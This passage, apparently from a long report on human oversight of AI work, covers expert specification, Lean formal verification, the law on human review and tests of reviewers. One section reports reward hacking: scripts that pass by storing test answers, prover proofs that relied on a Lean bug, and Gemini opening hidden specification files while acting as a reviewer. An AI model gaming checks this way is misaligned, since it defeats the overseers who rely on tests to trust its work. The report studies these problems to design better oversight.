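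The rebuilding test measures whether a specification is complete, not whether it is correct. If Paltenghi and Chandra had applied their method to the faulty payroll script, the specification would probably have recorded that all hours on the timesheet count towards overtime. An agent could then have reproduced the mistake and still earned full marks.

### Does expertise pay off at this stage?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of how expertise affects work with agents, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

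A Claude model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, which is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they could say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. The payroll manager has this kind of expertise.

The model also judged whether each session succeeded. It counted a session as a "verified success" only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions and users with at least intermediate expertise in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations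 29%.

Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, in the same month and on the same subject, so experts' choice of easier tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But this is still a correlation, and the way the model rated users could have exaggerated it. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly for other reasons could have made its user look more expert. Experts may also ask for tests more often, which would give the model more evidence of success. The payroll script would have counted as a verified success because all its tests passed.

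The study also doesn't separate what people specified at the start from what they corrected along the way. A typical session had about four rounds of instructions. The results are therefore evidence that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent, but weaker evidence for specifying everything in advance.

Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, with little gain beyond that, so organisations with competent staff but few leading experts should still get most of it. This may not hold for rare cases. A payroll manager with 20 years' experience might think of the holiday rule when a merely competent one would not, and the transcript would look equally successful with or without it.

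A data-science contest also suggests that people contribute most by defining the problem. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 teams, which could use any AI tools, with AI systems working alone. The AI systems would have ranked between 9th and 14th. The better teams added knowledge of the industry, for instance by writing rules the AI had not generated. But the teams had ten days, while the AI systems had only ten minutes per challenge, and the organisers had designed the challenges to reward specialist knowledge. The rankings therefore can't show how large the human advantage would be under equal conditions.

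### A large change that nobody reviewed

In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) describes what happened when a developer relied on a specification and did no code review. The program was a coding assistant of about 718,000 lines. When a user closed its panel, any AI request still running stopped. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, so that the user could reopen the panel and see the answer still arriving, with nothing missing or repeated. This was difficult because much of the program depended on the panel staying open.

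Abenhaïm described the problem in ordinary language, and the agent turned it into a formal specification that affected 110 files. New sessions of the same agent compared the specification with the existing code 14 times. They made about 85 corrections and found further dependencies, which brought the number of files to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the specification, and the agent wrote the code in less than two and a half hours.

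After fixing errors that the compiler and existing tests had found, the agent audited the new code against the frozen specification 17 times and made another 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two audits in a row found nothing. Nobody ran the program until then. It worked the first time, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions. The change affected 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in AI use.

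That result is impressive, but it is a single case. Abenhaïm designed the agent, did the work and reported on it, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. Nobody tried the same task another way for comparison. Thirty good sessions also don't rule out bugs. A bug that occurs in one session in 20 has about a one-in-five chance of not occurring in 30 sessions.

The fifth audit of the code led to two corrections, the eighth to 13 and the fifteenth to ten, so an audit that found little did not mean that the work was nearly finished. Abenhaïm nevertheless froze the specification as soon as one audit found nothing, although the previous audit had led to eight corrections.

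It is also not a pure case of expert specification, because the agent wrote and audited the specification and Abenhaïm only skimmed it. But Abenhaïm had built the whole program and knew which parts were error-prone, and the request included warnings about them. The agent also had about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, including hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm had added after earlier failures. Someone who copied the procedure without this experience might get a much worse result.

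### Turning repeated corrections into rules

Some software teams use specifications to reduce human review. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners and found that they divide supervision into layers. Written instructions guide the agent, automatic checks test its output, and people judge what the checks can't cover. One software architect estimated that "two thirds of the time go into specification refinement" and said that reviewing AI code by hand took three to four times as long as generating it.

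The automatic checks matter because an agent can overlook a written instruction. If the payroll manager adds "don't count holiday hours towards overtime" to the instructions, the next script may still count them, but it will fail if the manager has also added a test with 36 hours of work and eight of holiday. One interviewee therefore wanted every important rule to have an automatic check. When reviewers keep finding the same fault, the team can write a check for it and focus on other things.

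These accounts come from five people, one of whom later became a co-author, and the researchers did not measure whether the method reduced faults. The method also wasn't widespread in a late 2025 survey of 50 software professionals, where only 13 said they used instruction files and six said they worked from structured requirements.

### Why not have another AI review the work?

Zietsman (2026) argues that having a second AI review the first one's code is circular without a specification, because the second AI can compare the code only with the code itself and with its own knowledge, which may have the same gaps as the first AI's.

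Zietsman tested this with small programs that each contained one planted error. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, every time, but was less reliable when the code broke a convention of a particular trade. One program estimated interest rates between two dates by a method that bond traders don't use, and Claude missed the error in all five attempts.

In a further experiment, four AI tools each reviewed five programs five times and found the error in 57 of 100 reviews. All 20 reviews of a medical program missed that it broke a rule against using certain codes for external causes as the main diagnosis. Another program swapped the required fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft, and all five of Claude's reviews said the swapped figures were correct.

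The written specifications caught every error, but Zietsman wrote them after planting the errors and knew what they had to catch. The experiment therefore confirms that a machine will reliably enforce a rule once somebody has written it down, but it doesn't measure how often people would think of the rule. Every program also contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure a false-alarm rate to go with the 57% hit rate.

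Zietsman discarded one earlier run because comments in the programs stated the conventions, which gave the reviewer something to compare the code with. A company can help an AI reviewer in the same way. Most models will have no information about its private policy on holiday hours, but once the payroll manager has written the policy down, an AI reviewer is much more likely to detect a script that breaks it.

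### Mathematics, where the check is strictest

Tests usually cover only a few cases, but in mathematics a machine can check an entire proof against a specification. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write definitions, a statement and a proof of it. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

Translating a major proof into Lean used to take teams of volunteers. Now AI can write the Lean code, as Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean has also become a condition for announcing some results. In September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because the Lean check was not finished.

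People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, that its definitions are right, and that the proof adds no assumptions. They had a head start with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof because its formal statement came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. OpenAI changed only technical details such as names and notation, so people outside the company had settled what would count as a solution before the AI found one. Mathematicians also used statements from the collection to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, two other famous questions.

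Lean's guarantee covers only what is written in Lean, though, not a paper that explains the proof in ordinary language. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a faulty proof of a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to put that argument into Lean. Their proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a valid proof, even though the argument it had been given was wrong.

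Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work too. One estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't dispute the final theorem or claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use that estimate can't rely on Lean and has to check the paper's argument.

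### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A wrong formal statement is a more serious problem, because Lean will accept a valid proof of something nobody meant to prove. According to a post by the mathematician John Baez, an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof for the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal version.

Problem 124 is a subtler case. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a formal version of it, and some people announced that AI had solved a problem open for 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, explained in Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which did not seem to settle the harder one from the original paper. Bloom thought Erdős might have misstated the problem in the easier version. The formal statement matched one of the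 sources, so checking it against that text would have revealed no error. It took someone who knew the problem's history to see that the harder version was the interesting one. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had often had to work out the most sensible reading of Erdős's problems for the website.

Errors in formal statements are common. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong. (The collections exist in several overlapping versions, so some faults appear more than once.)

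Some errors come from small differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics. In Lean, 36 − 40 equals 0 if both are natural numbers. This would suit the overtime rule, but it can make other calculations wrong. One problem in the collections assumed something that could never be true in Lean. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any mathematics.

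Even careful review doesn't remove all such errors. Every statement in *Formal Conjectures* has to pass review by people who know both Lean and the field of mathematics in question. Contributors have still had to fix 291 statements that did not mean what they were supposed to. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful to the original problem:

- Seven had slightly changed the problem without making it easier.
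- Four were impossible to prove as written, so even a perfect AI would have failed.
- Three were weaker than intended, so an AI could have passed without solving the real problem.

The last group is the most dangerous because the AI succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look again. An impossible statement is more likely to attract attention because every attempt fails. Similarly, if the manager writes $590 instead of $950 in a payroll test, no sensible script will pass, and somebody will probably investigate. The missing holiday test doesn't cause a failure that would prompt anyone to investigate.

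*Formal Conjectures* therefore tests the statements themselves. It proves simple facts about new definitions to check that they behave as expected, and more than a third of the collection consists of such supporting statements. It also uses AI systems to try to prove and disprove the open problems. When an attempt succeeds, the statement often turns out to be wrong. Several attempts to formalise Erdős's problem 978 even improved the original mathematics by showing that his question needed conditions he had not written down.

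### Passing the check without doing the work

An AI can also pass a correct set of tests without doing the work they were meant to check. A payroll script that only stores the three answers, $760, $800 and $950, would pass all three tests but be useless for any other timesheet. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. If developers train a model by rewarding it for passing tests, they reward any method that passes, including this one.

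Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a certain command report success without a valid proof. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had claimed for it relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained in this way to find any loophole that earns them a reward. Zietsman ran into a similar problem when Google's Gemini, acting as a reviewer, opened the files containing the specifications before answering. Zietsman had to repeat the test with those files out of reach.

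These individual cases don't show how often such things happen, but they do suggest some precautions. The company can hide some payroll tests from the agent, or generate new timesheets at random and compare the script's results with the formula's. Lean's developers have released a stricter checker that allows only standard assumptions and blocks some risky commands. *Formal Conjectures* adds a manual inspection whenever an AI appears to have solved an open problem.

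These precautions can make a requirement harder to evade, but they can't fix one that doesn't address the actual fault. Suppose the data scientist in the earlier example tells the agent not to use the "left the company" label as an input. The agent can obey and still use as inputs the activity figures from which it built the label. The data scientist's original requirement, that no column be used to build both the outcome and the predictors, would forbid this, but only someone who understands the fault is likely to write it.

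### What experts find hard to write down

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but have trouble putting it into words. Two of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees said that teams can't formalise all their assumptions about how a program should be built. AI code may pass every check and still be hard to maintain. One interviewee described such code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another had to rebuild a feature from scratch because its structural problems became visible only after months of AI-generated changes.

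Zietsman lists other faults that are hard to specify. Some programs have too many combinations of inputs for anyone to describe, although automatically generated tests can help. Some faults depend on timing or on a network failure and appear only when the program is running. A specification can also be precise and consistent but wrong about what people need, and then the checks will confirm the wrong result.

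One answer is to show experts examples instead of asking them for rules. The payroll manager forgot to mention holidays, but might well have noticed the extra $40 on a sample payslip for a holiday week. The company could have the manager look at 20 varied payslips before the script goes live, and turn every objection into a test. This is output review, but it uses a small sample to improve the specification. It would catch the holiday error only if the sample included a holiday week, so it helps to choose unusual cases on purpose.

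Another answer is to learn from failures, as Abenhaïm did with the agent's standing instructions. This is reasonable for payroll, where the company can correct an overpayment the following month, but it is a poor way to learn the rules for a drug dose, because the first failure may kill someone. Experts may also be reluctant to write down knowledge that could make them replaceable, which is part of the economic problem described earlier.

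Some work will always be left for a person to review, however much experts specify in advance. If nobody can define what makes a design easy to maintain, for example, someone with good judgement still has to look at the design. But that person can give it more attention if machines have already checked everything that people could specify.

### Who checks the specification?

Somebody also has to judge whether the specification is right, and that person, like a reviewer of finished work, must be able to tell a sound one from a flawed one. In the data-science experiment described earlier, people pointed out fewer than half of the planted flaws even when they reviewed a short plan.

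AI can't yet take over this job entirely. *Formal Conjectures* uses AI to compare formal statements with their sources, but people make the final decision. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning in Lean, the AI missed three false statements in several rounds of checking. It kept failing to prove them and reorganised its proofs more and more drastically, until a person showed that the statements were false by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before an AI tries to prove it, and treat repeated failure as a sign that the statement may be false.

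Checking a specification can also require two kinds of expertise. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean may miss that subtraction works differently there, while a Lean programmer may not know which version of an Erdős problem matters. The payroll manager knows the holiday policy but may not be able to read the test code. A programmer can translate each test back into a plain example for the manager to confirm, such as "36 hours of work and eight of holiday should pay $880".

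One large advantage of reviewing a specification rather than the work itself is that people can often state a problem they couldn't solve. Mathematicians could say what would count as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem without having one, and the payroll manager doesn't need to know how to program. So an expert may still be able to specify work that the AI now does better.

This advantage disappears when the hard part is knowing what to ask for. Two participants in that experiment saw the problem with the quitting model's label, and either could have written a requirement that caught every faulty model. The other participants would probably have left that requirement out.

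## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Lawmakers often require a human reviewer, but they seldom define how capable the reviewer must be and hardly ever require anyone to test that ability. Most AI work falls outside such laws. A company can usually use an agent's payroll script or sales report without reviewing it, as long as the company accepts responsibility for the result. The stricter rules cover decisions that can seriously harm people, such as who gets a job or a medicine.

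### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on human oversight of AI. It requires oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Article 14 applies mainly to developers, who must design a high-risk system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. They must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to keep in mind that people may trust the system's output automatically or too much.

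Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that the organisations must also support those people properly.

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

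The quitting model would probably count as high-risk if the personnel department used it to decide on promotions. The company would then have to assign somebody competent to oversee it, but the Act doesn't define competence. Laux (2023) made this criticism of the draft in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, and the adopted text still names no qualifications. The company might appoint the product manager after a half-day course, and they would still miss the leaked label. A data scientist would be a better choice but might miss it too, and Article 26 doesn't require the company to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches.

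Technical standards could fill this gap, but they are late. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Laux describes an employer who hands the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box for "instructed well". The employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work, and Laux admits that such testing is slow and expensive.

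The Act also doesn't generally require anyone to read each output before it takes effect. A person must be able to monitor the system and step in, and how closely they watch depends on the risk. For biometric identification, however, two people must verify a match before the organisation acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

The European Parliament had proposed telling overseers not to interfere where doing so would increase the risk or make the system perform worse. That would have addressed cases where a reviewer overrules a system that judges better than they do, but the adopted article leaves out the proposal.

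### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention.

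The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank could pay someone to approve every automated refusal and then argue that a human had made the decisions. As Laux recounts, European data protection authorities responded that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Their guidelines also call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

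The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard is demanding because it depends on results, so the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment would fail it however hard they tried.

The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the program's rating. When people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat it as if it were autonomous and to build in effective oversight. However, the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so a company that ignored this advice would not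 necessarily break the law.

### California requires a qualified professional

California has a more specific rule for health insurance. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

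This requires the reviewer to be competent in the subject of the case, whereas the AI Act requires competence with the AI system. An eye specialist who is well trained in AI may still be the wrong person to refuse a heart operation. That makes sense given the evidence that expertise carries over only partly to neighbouring fields.

A licensed reviewer may still not read the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the California rule would forbid this for decisions it covers, but enforcing it would require someone to check how long the doctors took.

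The ban covers denials, delays and changes, so insurers can probably let AI approve requests without a doctor reading them. Some doubt remains because the law reserves any "determination" of medical necessity for professionals. Treating approvals differently makes sense from the patient's point of view, because a wrong denial may harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

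### Utah's permission to go without review

Utah has set out conditions under which doctors can stop reviewing prescriptions before they take effect. Its Office of AI Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company if the profession's regulator agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement to do this with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The AI may not start new medicines, change doses or renew controlled substances.

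State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

The text of Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries the signatures despite its title, sets out how review shrinks over time:

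| Stage | What licensed physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The state has since tightened the first condition. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office still has to approve the change. This is an improvement because the programme covers 191 drugs, so the earlier requirement of 250 patients might have meant only one or two renewals of a typical drug.

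By August 2026 the AI had not sent any renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October, and continuing it requires a new decision by the office. The state has approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

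In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and called for the programme to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

### What an agreement rate can prove

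Utah decides whether to relax review partly by how often doctors agree with the AI. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information before approving, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected, so that procedure could correct a mistaken objection but couldn't reveal a fault the first doctor had missed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of AI Policy's own early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents.

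A deeper problem with using agreement as a test is that the AI can pass because the doctor is careless. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, 20 of them unsafe. A doctor who objects to 80% of the unsafe renewals and 10% of the safe ones makes 16 correct objections and 98 mistaken ones, and so agrees with the AI 88.6% of the time. A doctor who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time. Utah's newer pilot for treating acne requires at least 95% agreement before review can move to after the prescription, a threshold the AI would meet only with the second doctor.

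The acne pilot has some protection against this, because two doctors must independently approve each prescription at first and the AI must not miss any of its compulsory stopping rules. But both doctors can get used to trusting a reliable system. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. A better test would plant some requests that the doctors ought to refuse, without telling them.

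The number of cases reviewed matters too. If reviewers who catch every error found nothing wrong with 250 renewals, the state could be 95% confident only that the AI gets fewer than about 1.2% wrong. That error rate might be good enough for an allergy spray but not for a blood thinner, and Doctronic's original list includes both.

### Can a duty to review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame that employee instead of the managers who chose the system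 or the company that sold it.

Laux similarly worries that an ineffective reviewer may persuade people to trust a system they should avoid. Laux also uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, whereas a human overseer may absorb the blame and protect the technology.

Green would require an institution, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that type of decision and to show evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes. The public would then review and approve the plan. Utah does part of this by publishing its agreements and relaxing review in stages, but the medical board should have heard about the arrangement before it started.

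Laux wants institutions to plan for unreliable reviewers, much as democracies limit the power of officials they don't fully trust. Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's competence, accountability before the courts, and transparency. For the quitting model, this could mean appointing two reviewers for one-year terms, publishing their reasons, and letting employees challenge the result. Laux designed the principles mainly for public bodies but thinks they can be relevant to companies too.

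These criticisms seem right about the danger of a nominal reviewer, but they don't justify abolishing review. If an agency removed the employee and changed nothing else, it would be clearer who was responsible, but the algorithm would still be faulty. Green's proposal is stronger because it also allows the conclusion that the agency shouldn't use the algorithm at all. Its main weakness is cost. It also offers little control over private companies, which don't normally put their software to a public vote.

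### Would the law accept a specification instead?

None of these rules mentions expert specification by name, but their wording suggests how far each would accept it.

| Rule | Can work take effect unreviewed? | Could a specification replace the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Often, if a competent person can monitor and intervene | Only partly |
| GDPR, serious decisions | Only under an exception | No |
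| California, refusals of care | No | No |
| Utah's renewal pilots | Yes, once the state approves | Largely, within set limits |

Under the AI Act, experts could write requirements for the quitting model and have a script enforce them. A person could then have less output to read, but a competent person would still have to oversee the model in use. Under the GDPR, a decision checked only by another program is still automated, however good the experts who specified that program. California requires a professional to consider the individual patient, which nobody can do in advance.

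Utah comes closest to accepting a specification written in advance in place of a doctor's review of each case. Its office states that a physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Experts also agree in advance on the list of drugs and on when a case must go to a doctor. For future pilots that start new treatments, the office wants fixed, rule-based limits on what the AI may prescribe. The protocol therefore replaces much of the reading of individual requests, and doctors check a sample later.

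*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, also lists the possibility of licensing AI somewhat as the state licenses physicians, with evaluated training and a monitored "digital residency". The competence test would then apply to the AI as well as to its reviewers.

### Who is liable?

Under output review, an injured person can usually sue the professional who approved the work, that professional's employer, or both. In a negligence case, courts generally ask whether the professional took reasonable care. A reviewer who missed a fault that no competent colleague would have found may therefore escape liability, and the injured person may get nothing unless the employer or the developer has to pay. Reviewers may protect themselves by objecting too often, like the radiologists who felt compelled to follow up AI findings they doubted.

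When AI is deployed without supervision, there is no reviewer to blame, so claims are more likely to target the organisation that chose to use the AI, or its developer. A revised EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not harms such as a missed promotion.

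Utah's agreement makes Doctronic responsible for its system and preserves patients' right to sue. According to the office, companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. A physician's name also appears on every prescription, which the office presents as a guarantee that somebody is accountable. But in the signed agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handles. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the request, but it makes the name a much weaker safeguard.

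The courts haven't settled how malpractice law applies here. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains this is mostly because nobody has asked them to yet.

Liability under expert specification is even less certain. If the payroll script underpaid people because of a missing test, the company would still owe them their wages, and its contracts would determine whether it could recover anything from whoever wrote the tests. An omission in a medical protocol could injure many patients before anyone noticed, and each might have a claim against the physicians who wrote it. Those physicians would have good reason to send every doubtful case to a doctor. Doctronic's AI already declines 28% of renewal requests, and the doctors who reviewed those cases thought 31% of the refusals were too cautious.

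## How can an organisation choose for a given task?

An organisation can choose in three steps. It measures whether its reviewers can tell good work from bad, asks a few questions about the task, and then keeps auditing the work it leaves unreviewed. Each step has precedents, but no one seems to have tested the whole sequence.

### Step one: measure the reviewers

Suppose a company gives a reviewer 50 items with a planted error and 50 correct ones. The reviewer flags 30 of the faulty items and 10 of the correct ones, so the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%.

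In the test, three quarters of the flagged items were faulty. In real work the share can be far lower. If the AI gets 5% of its items wrong, 1,000 items contain 50 faulty ones and 950 correct ones. The reviewer flags 30 of the faulty items and 190 of the correct ones, so only about 14% of the 220 flagged items are faulty. The review still lowers the share of faulty items among those accepted from 5% to 2.6%. Under the value-of-review formula, with the notebook example's times for reading and false alarms, the review is worthwhile only if a missed error loses more than about 29 hours.

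A test of this size gives only rough figures. The true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and the true false-alarm rate from 11% to 33%. A test on ordinary work would be much less precise, because ordinary work contains so few faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a natural sample of 100 items with two defects, where missing one defect changes the measured hit rate by 50 percentage points.

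Planting an error requires an item that is known to be right. In the protocol from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), designed to test AI judgement in science, the tester works out the answer independently, keeps that verified version, and introduces one known change. For the quitting model, a data scientist could take a sound notebook and replace the recorded departures with a label built from the activity figures. The protocol also compares a neutral condition with one that explicitly asks for an audit. That comparison could be useful for human reviewers too, because someone who spots the fault only when told to look for one may miss it in routine review.

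Reviewers who notice that half the test items are faulty will probably flag items more readily than they do at work. The company can avoid this by planting errors in the normal stream of work, but the test then takes longer. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, the test needs 1,000 items to include 50 planted errors. The company also has to make sure that no planted error takes effect.

The US Transportation Security Administration has long tested airport screeners by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to them, alongside those of real patients. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites these precedents in arguing for similar tests at AI companies, where nobody has published one for the people who review AI agents' work. The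 paper proposes planting flaws across all of the agents' activity, because AI monitors decide most of what people get to see. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. If a monitor forwards half of the planted flaws and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the system catches 30%, but a test of the reviewer alone would show only the 60%.

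Asking reviewers how sure they are cannot replace a test. When Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people oversee a coding agent, participants were often highly confident even though they had missed silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A planted-error test probably makes reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. In baggage screening, the projected weapons also make operators more vigilant, according to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020). That is a good reason to keep planting errors, but the measured hit rate may not hold once the planting stops.

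The errors may also be too easy to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. AI models caught too many of the first set for it to be a useful test, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Tests of human reviewers should therefore include omissions too, like the missing holiday rule in the payroll example.

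Errors that people invent are likely to resemble human errors, so they may not match the errors in AI work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons to expect this mismatch. AI errors may differ from the human errors that reviewers are used to, and training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people.

An organisation can check for this mismatch with a ratio that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes for software security. It divides the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own faults by the miss rate on faults planted independently. A ratio of 1 means the planted faults were a fair test, and a higher ratio means they were too easy to find.

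Suppose half of all notebooks are simple and half are difficult. The agent gets 1% of the simple ones and 9% of the difficult ones wrong, and the reviewer misses 20% of the faults in simple notebooks and 60% in difficult ones. Planted errors spread evenly over both kinds give a miss rate of 40%. Since the agent is wrong 5% of the time overall, the company would expect 2% of notebooks to be faulty and get through. The actual figure is

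½ × (1% × 20% + 9% × 60%) = 2.8%

because the agent makes most of its errors where the reviewer is weakest. The reviewer misses 56% of the agent's own faults, and the ratio is 56/40, or 1.4.

To calculate the ratio for real work, someone has to find the agent's faults another way, such as by slowly checking some finished items a second time. The second check will also miss some faults, probably the same hard ones, so the true ratio may be higher than the calculated one. The most realistic planted errors are copies of faults that the current agent made and someone later caught.

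### Step two: ask about the task

Whether to use the reviewers at all depends on four questions about the task:

- What is the worst loss a single error could cause?
- Can somebody undo it?
- How soon does the outcome show whether the work was right?
- Can a machine check the result?

The third question matters because losses mount until somebody notices the errors. If an unsupervised AI handles 1,000 items a day and gets 1% wrong, and each error costs $5, the company loses $50 a day. That is trivial if complaints arrive the next morning, but it adds up to $12,500 if nobody finds out for 250 working days.

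| Answers | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, easy to undo, errors soon show | Unsupervised deployment | Sorting product photographs |
| A machine can check nearly everything that matters, and the task recurs | Expert specification | Calculating weekly pay |
| Serious loss, no adequate machine check, reviewers did well in step one | Output review | Drafting a contract that an experienced lawyer reads |
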